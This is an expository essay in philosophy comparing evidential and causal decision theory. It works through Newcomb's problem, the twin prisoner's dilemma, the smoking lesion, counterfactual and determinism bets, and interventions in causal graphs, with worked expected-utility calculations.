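# Acausal Dependence Between Agents and Interventions in Causal Decision Theory

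## Newcomb's problem, identical twins and two ways to value an act

Decision theory, a branch of philosophy shared with economics and statistics, studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the states the world might be in and assigns each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. For each act, it multiplies the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the largest sum.

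The rule does not specify which probabilities to use, which matters when an act is strong evidence about a fact it does not cause. Suppose a woman knows that an exact copy of herself faces the same choice in a sealed room elsewhere. She learns a good deal about the copy's choice by making her own, although neither can affect the other. Such a link between a choice and a fact it does not cause is an acausal dependence. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should take these links into account by choosing the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should instead choose the act with the best expected causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause.

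The two ways to value an act rarely lead to different choices in everyday decisions, because an act is usually evidence for the things it causes. Philosophers have therefore debated them mostly through a few invented cases.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best known of these cases in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 paper. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor correctly predicts 99% of one-boxers and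 99% of two-boxers. She cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

Her payoff depends on her choice and on what the opaque box already holds:

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Applying EDT requires conditional probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the probability of a state S conditional on an act A, written P(S | A), as P(S and A) / P(A), for any A whose probability is not zero. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 past players, half took one box. The predictor foresaw the choice of 495 of those 500, and they found the million. The probability of the million conditional on one-boxing is then 495/500, or 0.99. Of the 500 who took both boxes, five found the million, so its probability conditional on two-boxing is 5/500, or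 0.01.

EDT uses these conditional probabilities as its weights:

EDT value of A = the sum, over all states S, of P(S | A) × U(A and S)

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin in this calculation, which many readers of *Scientific American* sent in after the magazine described the problem in 1973. In his comments on their letters, published in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick reports their finding that one-boxing comes out ahead once the predictor's accuracy passes 0.5005, barely better than chance.

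A causal theorist keeps the payoffs and changes the weights. Let p be the agent's credence, meaning her degree of belief, that the million is in the box. Her choice has no effect on the contents, so the same p applies to both acts:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is. An agent who is nearly sure she will two-box should set p near 0.01, and she then compares $10,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing. One who has always thought of herself as a one-boxer sets p near 0.99 and compares $990,000 with $991,000, so she should take both boxes too. This reasoning doesn't depend on any hope of outwitting the predictor. The two-boxer fully expects to get $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best, as Nozick explained to the many letter-writers who had supposed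 otherwise.

### The dominance argument

The causal theorist's constant $1,000 advantage for two-boxing follows from a dominance argument, which requires no probabilities. One act dominates another when it does better in every state. In the table above, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns. The agent cannot change whether the million is there, so she should take both boxes.

Both camps agree that dominance reasoning can mislead when the states depend on the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying for her exam is a waste of an evening whether she is going to pass or fail. If her utility is 5 for passing with an evening of fun, 1 for passing without it, −2 for failing with fun and −8 for failing without, then not studying is better in either case. But studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. The expected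 utility of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. Her argument fails because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies.

So the states have to be independent of the acts, but the theories disagree about what independence means. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, which means P(S | A) must equal P(S). Causal theorists require only that the act have no influence on the state. The student's states meet neither condition, while Newcomb's states, a full box and an empty one, meet only the causal one.

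Nozick sets the usual table beside another whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". In the new table, two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act dominates. These states are probabilistically independent of the choice, since the predictor is 99% likely to be right either way. But they depend causally on it, because the forecast is already made and the agent's choice now makes it right or wrong. Each camp can therefore produce a table whose states are independent of the choice in the sense it requires, and the two tables lead to opposite answers.

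Two-boxers have a second argument, also from Nozick. Suppose a trusted friend helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent already knows what the advice will be, so she may as well take both boxes even without the friend. An evidential theorist has to accept that one-boxing is right even though someone who knew all the facts would advise against it.

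As the philosopher Brian Skyrms noted in 1982, this has the odd consequence that an agent who follows EDT would pay $500 not to be shown what is in the opaque box. If she could see inside, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so looking would be strong evidence that the predictor had foreseen two-boxing and left the box empty.

The most obvious argument for evidential decision theory is that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers nearly always with a thousand. Evidential theorists can also point out that probabilistic independence has an exact definition, whereas causation is notoriously hard to define, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop it from philosophy altogether. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* adds that, on a standard theory of utility, the EDT value of an act is how desirable it is that the act be performed, so a causal theorist must hold that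 a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts.

Causal theorists accept that last description but deny that it is an embarrassment. An agent should welcome the news that she is about to one-box, because people who do so tend to have a million waiting. But her choice does not help put the million there. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* distinguishes auspicious acts, which are signs of good outcomes, from efficacious acts, which produce them, and favors efficacy when the two conflict.

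People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was, a remark quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American*, 89 were for one box and 37 for two. Philosophers favoured two-boxing, and decision theorists did so more strongly. According to the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of 1,071 philosophers endorsed one-boxing and 39% two-boxing, while among the 48 decision theorists 21% endorsed one-boxing and 73% two-boxing. The decision theorists' majority is large, but the group is small, and people who find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to take up the subject.

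### The twin prisoner's dilemma

A being that forecasts human choices with 99% accuracy may seem too fanciful to build a theory on. The next case does without one. In a prisoner's dilemma two players, unable to communicate, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the twin version the game takes place once, and the other player is an exact or near copy of the agent, who knows this. She cares only about her own payoff:

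| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose that, whichever act the agent chooses, the chance that the twin does the same is 99%. The EDT values are:

- Cooperate: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 0 = 2.97
- Defect: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04

For CDT, let q be the agent's credence that the twin cooperates. Since nothing passes between the rooms, q is the same for both acts:

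- Cooperate: 3q
- Defect: 5q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is at least 1, so it dominates, just as two-boxing did. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two cases are the same problem. He wrote that he would defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because the other player's choice will help or harm him whatever he himself does.

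EDT and CDT can give different answers even when the two agents are not nearly identical. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes two suspects facing prison, each only 80% confident that the other will choose as she does. If both stay silent, they serve one year each, and if both confess, they serve five. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner serves eight. Under EDT, staying silent is better because its expected sentence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4 years, compared with 0.8 × 5 = 4 years for confessing. Under CDT, confessing is still better.

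The evidential calculation does not imply that the agent makes her twin cooperate. The figure of 0.99 is how confident she should be about the twin's choice, given her own. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether she may use that figure to choose her act. In this game, twins who both follow CDT, and so don't use it, get 1 each, while twins who both follow EDT get 3 each. A causal theorist can accept that the EDT twins are better off and still maintain that either of them would have done better by defecting, given what the other did.

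### The smoking lesion

The evidential theorist has done better so far, but does worse in a medical case that goes back to Skyrms. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with the same stakes as Newcomb's problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but the two are correlated because some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without being able to observe whether she has the lesion.

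The lesion is a common cause, meaning an earlier factor that influences two things and so makes them correlate, though neither affects the other. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, the cancer rates are as follows.

| | People with the lesion | People without it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 99% | 1% | 89.2% |
| Non-smokers | 99% | 1% | 10.8% |

Smoking looks disastrous in the right-hand column but makes no difference in the other two. Statisticians call this screening off: once one knows whether a person has the lesion, learning that she smokes gives no further evidence about cancer. The agent does not know whether she has the lesion, so for her the act remains evidence. The EDT value of smoking is $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000, and that of refraining is $892,000. By EDT she should refrain, even though she enjoys smoking. By CDT her chance of cancer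 is the same whatever she does, so smoking is better by $1,000.

Here most people side with CDT. Refraining cannot remove a lesion and can only spare the agent bad news. In a 1972 letter, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason". Nozick's own example is a man who does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both an early, painful death and a tendency towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because a taste for the academic life would suggest that he has the gene. The son's career does not affect who his father was, and Nozick calls the reasoning "perfectly wild".

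Defenders of EDT reply that the case misdescribes what a real agent would know. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, the agent can notice whether she has that desire. Noticing it is bad news, but smoking then gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Among people who feel the same craving, smokers and non-smokers have the same rate of cancer, so under EDT, too, she should smoke. This argument is called the "tickle defence", after the inner tickle that screens off the act from the disease. It works only to the extent that agents can recognise their own motives. Stalnaker had ruled it out in his version of the smoking case by stipulating that the man has no independent way to discover his disposition. Another drawback, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, is that a version of EDT that uses the defence to justify smoking will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

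In both the lesion case and Newcomb's problem, an earlier process that the agent cannot affect has settled whether she gets $1,000,000, and she decides only whether to add $1,000. Anyone who would both smoke and one-box therefore has to explain why the cases differ. Nozick put this challenge to one-boxers, but he allowed that whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares think they have found such a reason: the predictor, unlike the lesion, works from a model of the agent's reasoning.

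### Four relations between a choice and a fact

Judging that proposal requires distinguishing four relations that are all called "correlation." Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate several of them with pocket calculators.

A scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays. The display causes her note, which would have been different if the display had been different. The causation runs only one way, since changing the note does not change the display.

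A is **evidence for** B when P(B | A) is greater than P(B). The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, although the first toss has no influence on the second. Evidence is symmetric, because the definition of conditional probability implies that if A raises the probability of B, then B raises the probability of A. Evidence also depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer knows the coin's exact bias, the first toss is not evidence about the second.

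Two things can **share a common cause**, as smoking and cancer do in the lesion world, where a lesion causes both. Each is then typically evidence for the other, but not once the common cause is known.

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe each add 6,288 and 1,048. An observer who sees 7,336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows the same. Calculators on Earth do have common causes far back in the history of engineering, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine finding the second calculator on the far side of the universe, where aliens developed arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, because both calculators compute the same sum. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

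The three cases mix these relations in different proportions.

| | Does the choice cause the fact? | Is it evidence for the fact? | Is there a common cause? | Is there a shared computation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | No | Yes | Yes, if the predictor studied the agent beforehand | Yes, if the predictor modelled her reasoning |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | Usually, such as the copying that made the twin | Yes, so far as the copy is exact |
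| Smoking lesion | No | Yes, unless a noticed desire screens it off | Yes, the lesion | No |

An evidential theorist decides by the second column, whatever explains it. A causal theorist decides by the first, where every entry is "no", and so treats the three cases alike. People who want to cooperate with a twin and also smoke seem to be responding to the last column. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory builds on that response. But a causal theorist may doubt that a shared computation is more than an elaborate common cause, and the twin case can't settle this by itself because it normally involves both. Which of the four relations should count when an agent decides? Can CDT express the answer with its own tools, such as counterfactuals or the do-operator, which sets a variable in a causal diagram from outside?

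## Counterfactuals in causal decision theory

The first exact version of causal decision theory was a rule about "if" sentences. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper first published in 1978, start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. A sentence of the form "if I did A, O would result" is a counterfactual, and an agent can give it a probability as she can any other statement. The formula uses these probabilities as weights:

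CDT value of A = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(if I did A, O would result) × U(O)

EDT instead weights each outcome by P(O | A), so in Newcomb's problem it gives the million a weight of 0.99 for one-boxing. But the predictor decided yesterday whether to put the million in the box, so "if I took one box, I would get the million" and "if I took both, I would get the million and the thousand" are both true exactly when the million is already there.

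The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome would result. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives an example where there may be no such fact. Someone charges $100 for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. Both then have probability zero, so the formula assigns buying the ticket a value of zero, the same as declining.

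David Lewis's 1981 paper "Causal Decision Theory" has a more general formula that avoids this. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts:

CDT value of A = the sum, over all dependency hypotheses K, of P(K) × V(A and K)

Here V(A and K) is the value she expects if she does A and K is true. Lewis wrote each hypothesis as a list of counterfactuals, one for each act, that give the chance of each outcome if she did that act. For the coin, the relevant counterfactual is "if you bought the ticket, you would have an even chance of losing $99 or $100", so buying is worth −$99.50. Gallow shows that the two formulas give the same values when every chance is 0 or 1.

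Brian Skyrms preferred to define the hypotheses without counterfactuals, as full descriptions of the factors outside the agent's influence that causally affect the outcome. James Joyce uses an operation called imaging, which moves the probability of each way the world might be to the way, or ways, it might be if the agent did A. This allows for cases in which even the chances are indeterminate. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation", though Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this attitude too ecumenical. The differences do not affect the cases below, where each act has a determinate outcome.

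### The twin case in Lewis's formula

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal theorist needs only two dependency hypotheses: the twin cooperates whatever the agent does, or the twin defects whatever the agent does. With the payoffs given earlier and a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis, the values are:

- Cooperate: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5
- Defect: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3

Lewis's formula uses the unconditional probability that the twin cooperates, 0.5, for both acts, rather than the conditional probabilities, which are 0.99 given that the agent cooperates and 0.01 given that she defects. The correlation still helps determine the unconditional probability. An agent who is 90% sure she will defect should put it at 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. Cooperating is then worth about 0.32 and defecting about 1.43.

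The choice of hypotheses matters as much as their weights. A third hypothesis is "if I cooperated, my twin would too, and if I defected, my twin would too". On this matching hypothesis, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. Suppose the agent gives it probability m and divides the rest evenly between the other two. Cooperating is then worth 1.5 + 1.5m and defecting 3 − 2m, so Lewis's formula, unchanged, favours cooperation once m exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. Causal theorists set m at zero because nothing passes between the rooms, but that step depends on how they read the word "if".

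### Backtracking

In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara retells an example from Frank Jackson that shows two ways to read a counterfactual. Fred stands on the edge of a high roof and then steps down. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Each remark sounds true in its own setting. The first speaker holds the past fixed and changes only whether Fred jumps. The second reasons from the jump back to a past that would have led to it, which makes the remark a backtracking counterfactual.

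The matching hypothesis is also naturally read as a backtracking counterfactual. If the agent had cooperated, the habits of thought she shares with her twin would have been different, so the twin would have cooperated.

Lewis excluded backtracking counterfactuals because he thought only non-backtracking ones show what an act causes. He hoped to explain causation as counterfactual dependence between distinct events. On the second onlooker's reading, the net depends on Fred's jump, so the jump would count as a cause of the net.

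Lewis also proposed a way to evaluate the counterfactuals that remain. To work out what would happen if the agent did A, we consider a possible world exactly like the actual one until shortly before the act. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the past and the laws together fix what she actually does. For her to do something else, there has to be a "small miracle", a slight local breach of the actual laws, such as one extra neuron firing. After that, the world obeys the laws again. In the twin case, the miracle happens in the agent's head, and the twin does what the twin was going to do anyway.

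In 1981 the philosopher Terence Horgan allowed backtracking counterfactuals into the formula. Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT, objects in *Causal Decision Theory is false* that the result "would not deserve the name of Causal Decision Theory", but this does not show that its advice is bad. The smoking lesion raises a serious difficulty for Horgan's proposal. "If I had refrained from smoking, I would probably not have had the lesion" is a backtracker of the same form as the one about the twin. If the agent may use any backtracker, she should give up smoking to avoid a lesion that she already either has or lacks. Anyone who wants to cooperate with a twin and also smoke needs a rule that admits one backtracker and excludes the other.

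Ordinary English doesn't settle the rule, because people use both readings. Skyrms stipulated that his counterfactuals hold fixed everything except the choice and what it influences. Gallow notes that theorists who work with causal graphs, such as Reuben Stern, do the same.

### Betting on the past

Determinism makes the exclusion harder to defend, because the agent can then be certain that her act is correlated with the past. In Ahmed's main example, Billy offers Suzie two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

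| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism. She also thinks that she is free, at least in the sense that it makes sense for her to deliberate and for a decision theory to advise her. She can't affect the past, so by CDT she should use the same probability p for P in valuing both bets:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

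Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But Suzie knows in advance that if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. According to EDT, she should take Bet 2, and Ahmed agrees.

The small miracle makes Bet 1 look good. She would win $10 only if the past had determined that she take Bet 2 and a breach of the laws then let her take Bet 1, and she is sure that no such breach will occur. Ahmed says that taking Bet 1 amounts to staking $1 at 10 to 1 that the laws of nature will fail. A bookmaker could offer her the same pair of bets every day and collect a dollar each time.

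The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, and a causal theorist might accept the loss as two-boxers do. Adam Elga, whom McNamara quotes, thinks that anyone sympathetic to CDT is under some pressure to do so, because the dominance argument applies equally well to both cases. Ahmed replies that his example requires no fantastic being, only a belief in determinism, which many sensible people hold. He adds that everyone he asked preferred Bet 2, and that the causal theorists among them insisted their theory did not recommend Bet 1. The poll was informal, but its unanimity contrasts sharply with the divided opinion on Newcomb's problem.

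Rejecting determinism does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the laws make it 80% probable that a past condition Q held if Suzie takes the second bet, and 80% probable that Q did not hold if she takes the first. The first bet pays $3 if Q held and loses $1 if not, while the second pays $1 if Q held and loses $3 if not. The first bet leaves her $2 better off than the second whether or not Q held, so according to CDT she should take it. But she should expect to lose 20 cents on average if she takes the first bet and to gain 20 cents on average if she takes the second.

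Another defence changes what the counterfactuals hold fixed. The philosopher Cian Dorr keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ in microscopic ways. On his account, if Suzie had taken the other bet, the past would have differed just enough to cause that, so by CDT she should take Bet 2. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, answers with a new proposition: the laws, applied to yesterday's state as it actually was, determine that the agent takes Bet 2. An agent who holds the laws fixed must also hold this proposition fixed, so by CDT she should again take the losing bet. Dorr's account would not help the twins much either, because it keeps the large-scale past as it was, and a microscopic difference in the agent's history would not normally change what the twin does.

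### Betting on the laws

Elga combined a bet on the laws, adapted from another of Ahmed's examples, with a version of Newcomb's problem. In the bet, the agent is nearly certain that a deterministic theory D is true. She wins a prize if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she keeps it down and D is false. It seems obvious that she should raise her hand.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives a different answer. Suppose D is true and she raises her hand, so she wins. If she had kept it down, a small miracle would have made D false, and she would still have won. Now suppose D is true and she keeps her hand down, so she loses. If she had raised it, a small miracle would have made D false, and she would still have lost. Keeping her hand down therefore never has a lower CDT value than raising it, even though it is a bet against a theory she is nearly certain is true.

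In the second problem, H is the proposition that the past state of the world, given D, leads to her raising her hand. She gets $1,000,000 if H is true and an extra $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. Since H is about the past, this is a Newcomb problem, and a causal theorist thinks she should keep her hand down.

Elga proved that no single set of credences can support both answers. Write P-up for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P-down for those on the supposition that she doesn't. The proof allows the theory to make these suppositions in any way it likes, so long as it gives no probability to combinations that contradict D's own predictions. In outline:

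1. Raising her hand in the first problem requires P-up(D) to be greater than P-down(not D).
2. If her hand is up, D can be true only if H is, so P-up(D) is at most P-up(H).
3. Keeping her hand down in the second problem, however small the extra prize, requires P-up(H) to be at most P-down(H).
4. If her hand is down, H can be true only if D is false, so P-down(H) is at most P-down(not D).

Steps 2 to 4 imply that P-up(D) is at most P-down(not D), which contradicts step 1. Lewis's account satisfies step 3 but violates step 1. An account that holds the laws fixed satisfies step 1, but it makes H depend on her choice, so she raises her hand in the second problem and becomes a one-boxer.

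Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The proof assumes that the agent acts on the same credences in both problems. Fusco points out that a causal theorist's credences can change while she deliberates. As she leans towards an act, she grows more confident that a predictor foresaw it, and this changes the values of her options. Different prizes can therefore lead her from the same starting credences to different final ones.

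In Fusco's example, a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the resident would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted the trip. The resident begins 75% confident that she will stay, so the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. She leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays. In a second problem, the predictor has put $20 in the resident's bank account if she predicted staying, and there is $5 in Secaucus either way. Going is now better by $5 however confident the resident is that she will stay, so she goes. She follows CDT in both problems and starts each with the same beliefs. Fusco argues that Elga's agent can likewise become confident that she will raise her hand in her first problem and keep it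 down in her second.

If she faces both problems at once, they form a single new problem in which their prizes are added together. Keeping her hand down then dominates only if the extra Newcomb prize is larger than the prize for the bet on D, so a causal theorist need not insist that she keep it down.

Fusco's reply makes the sensible bet on D permissible, but it does not make the foolish one irrational. Suppose the agent in the first problem becomes sure that she will keep her hand down. She then thinks that if D is true, the past led to her keeping it down, so H is false. Holding this past fixed, she concludes that if she raised her hand, D would be false and she would win nothing. Keeping her hand down now looks at least as good as raising it. Fusco's preferred rule allows any act that still looks best once the agent is sure of doing it, so it lets her bet against a theory she firmly believes.

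McNamara tries to repair the counterfactuals instead. On this view, context makes certain questions salient, and their answers in the closest world where the agent acts differently must be the same as in the actual world. When the question is whether D is true, an agent should hold D fixed and bet on it. In the twin case, however, if the salient question were whether the two choices match, holding its answer fixed would bring back the matching hypothesis. McNamara lets causal beliefs help determine what to hold fixed, and a causal theorist would need those beliefs to exclude that question.

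Joyce doubts that these are real decisions. He argues that if D is true, one of the agent's options is impossible, although she doesn't know which, so she should compare the options only on the assumption that D is false. Kment objects with a bet on determinism. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who compares these options only on the assumption that determinism is false would bet against it to gain $1, even if she were almost certain that it is true and that she would lose $1,000,000.

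### When the choice may be predetermined

Kment's own proposal is to keep both the past and the laws fixed. When an agent evaluates an act, she should assume the act is compatible with all the facts her decision does not causally affect. In Suzie's case, taking Bet 1 is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1. Taking Bet 2 is compatible with them only if P is true, so Bet 2 is worth $1. She therefore takes Bet 2, without having to imagine a miracle.

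The rule coincides with EDT for an agent who is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and with CDT for one who is certain that they don't. For everyone else it is a weighted average:

Value of A = w × (EDT value if the choice is predetermined) + (1 − w) × (CDT value if it is not)

The weight w is her credence that the choice is predetermined, given that the facts beyond her influence are compatible with A.

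Applied to the twin prisoner's dilemma, this restores some of the correlation. Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that her choice is predetermined, and thinks herself equally likely to cooperate or defect. The facts beyond her influence are compatible with cooperating in all of the cases where the choice is open and in half of those where it is predetermined, so w is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The same holds for defecting. With the EDT values from the previous section, 2.97 and 1.04, and the CDT values of 1.5 and 3, the results are:

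- Cooperate: 1/3 × 2.97 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 1.99
- Defect: 1/3 × 1.04 + 2/3 × 3 = 2.35

She should still defect. If her credence in predetermination rose above about 61%, she should cooperate.

Beliefs about physics have an oddly large effect on the values of the acts, and the effect can be abrupt. Suppose a Newcomb player thinks there is an even chance that the million is in the box. If she is certain that the past leaves her choice even slightly open, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. These values stay the same even if she thinks the past gave one of the acts a 99.99% chance. If she becomes certain that the past fully determined her choice, one-boxing becomes worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. Kment replies that this jump is to be expected, because her credences about the box, on the assumption that each act is possible, change just as suddenly.

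Kment's rule has a more awkward consequence in the smoking lesion problem, where an agent who is certain of determinism must also use EDT. She must therefore refrain from smoking unless she notices a craving that screens off the evidence. Because she is certain that her choice is predetermined, its correlation with the lesion counts in her decision just as its correlation with her twin's choice does.

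## Interventions in causal graphs, and whether a choice is one

Causal theorists who use counterfactuals have to decide what stays fixed when an agent imagines acting differently, and the cases about determinism show how hard that is. Since the early 1990s, some of them have turned to causal graphs, which statisticians and computer scientists use to predict the effects of treatments and policies. A causal graph joins variables with arrows from direct causes to their effects and has no cycles. An intervention sets one variable to a value from outside the graph, cuts the arrows leading into it, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The method is exact, but it cuts the link between an agent and her twin only if her choice is an intervention.

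### Structural equations and the do-operator

Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, explains the method with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A court may order an execution (U). If it does, a captain signals (C) to two riflemen, X and Y. Each fires if and only if the captain signals, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner (D). Every variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The arrows run from U to C, from C to X and Y, and from X and Y to D. They show what causes what, and a set of structural equations adds exactly how each variable depends on its direct causes:

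- C = U
- X = C
- Y = C
- D = max(X, Y)

The right-hand side of each equation determines the left-hand side, and not the other way round.

Suppose the court gives the order. The intervention do(X = 0) shows what would have happened if X had not fired by replacing the equation X = C with X = 0. The order still stands, so the captain still signals, Y still fires and the prisoner dies. Someone who knows only that X did not fire would instead infer that the captain gave no signal, that Y did not fire either, and that the prisoner is alive. The two riflemen are related in the same way as the twins, and the captain corresponds to whatever the twins share.

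Most causes do not fully determine their effects, so the equations include error terms for influences the graph leaves out, and the graph comes with a probability distribution. The causal Markov condition connects the graph to the distribution by requiring that each variable, given the values of its direct causes, be independent of every variable that is not downstream of it. Therefore, if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause that screens off the correlation, and the graph has to include every common cause of its variables. Some correlations in quantum physics seem to violate the condition, but it works well for everyday causes.

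For a graph that meets the condition, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = the product, over all i, of P(xᵢ | the direct causes of Xᵢ)

An intervention on the variable Xⱼ removes that variable's factor and changes nothing else:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = x)) = the product, over all i except j, of P(xᵢ | the direct causes of Xᵢ)

This holds for combinations in which Xⱼ has the value x. All others have probability zero.

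### The twins as a graph

Suppose the agent and her twin are two runs of the same program, with source code S, on separate machines. The code is written either to cooperate or to defect, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. Each machine follows the code 99% of the time. In the other 1%, a stray voltage overrides the code and forces cooperation or defection with equal probability, independently in the two machines. The causal graph has an arrow from S to the agent's act A and another from S to the twin's act T, but none between A and T.

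Each act matches the code with probability 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995. If the agent treats her own cooperation as news, she reasons as follows:

1. Before she acts, the probability that she cooperates is 0.5 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.5.
2. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the code is cooperative, given that she cooperates, is 0.5 × 0.995 / 0.5 = 0.995.
3. The probability that her twin cooperates is then 0.995 × 0.995 + 0.005 × 0.005, or about 0.99.

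If she treats her cooperation as an intervention, the calculation goes differently:

1. The operation do(A = cooperate) removes the factor P(A | S), which erases the arrow from S to A.
2. Her act now carries no information about the code, so the probability that the code is cooperative stays at 0.5.
3. The probability that her twin cooperates is 0.5 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.5.

The same steps for defection give 0.01 when she conditions and 0.5 when she intervenes. With the payoffs used earlier, the results are:

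| | Twin cooperates, if she cooperates | Twin cooperates, if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.97 | 1.04 |
| Intervening on the act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

These are the values that EDT and Lewis's formula gave. Erasing the arrow into A has the same effect as Lewis's ban on backtracking, but doesn't require small miracles or judgements about which possible world is closest. The graph for the smoking lesion has the same shape, with the lesion in place of S, so this method treats the two cases alike and can't support both cooperating with a twin and smoking.

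### Is choosing an intervention?

Pearl's version of decision theory puts the do-operator directly into the formula for expected utility:

Value of x = the sum, over all outcomes y, of P(y | do(X = x)) × U(y)

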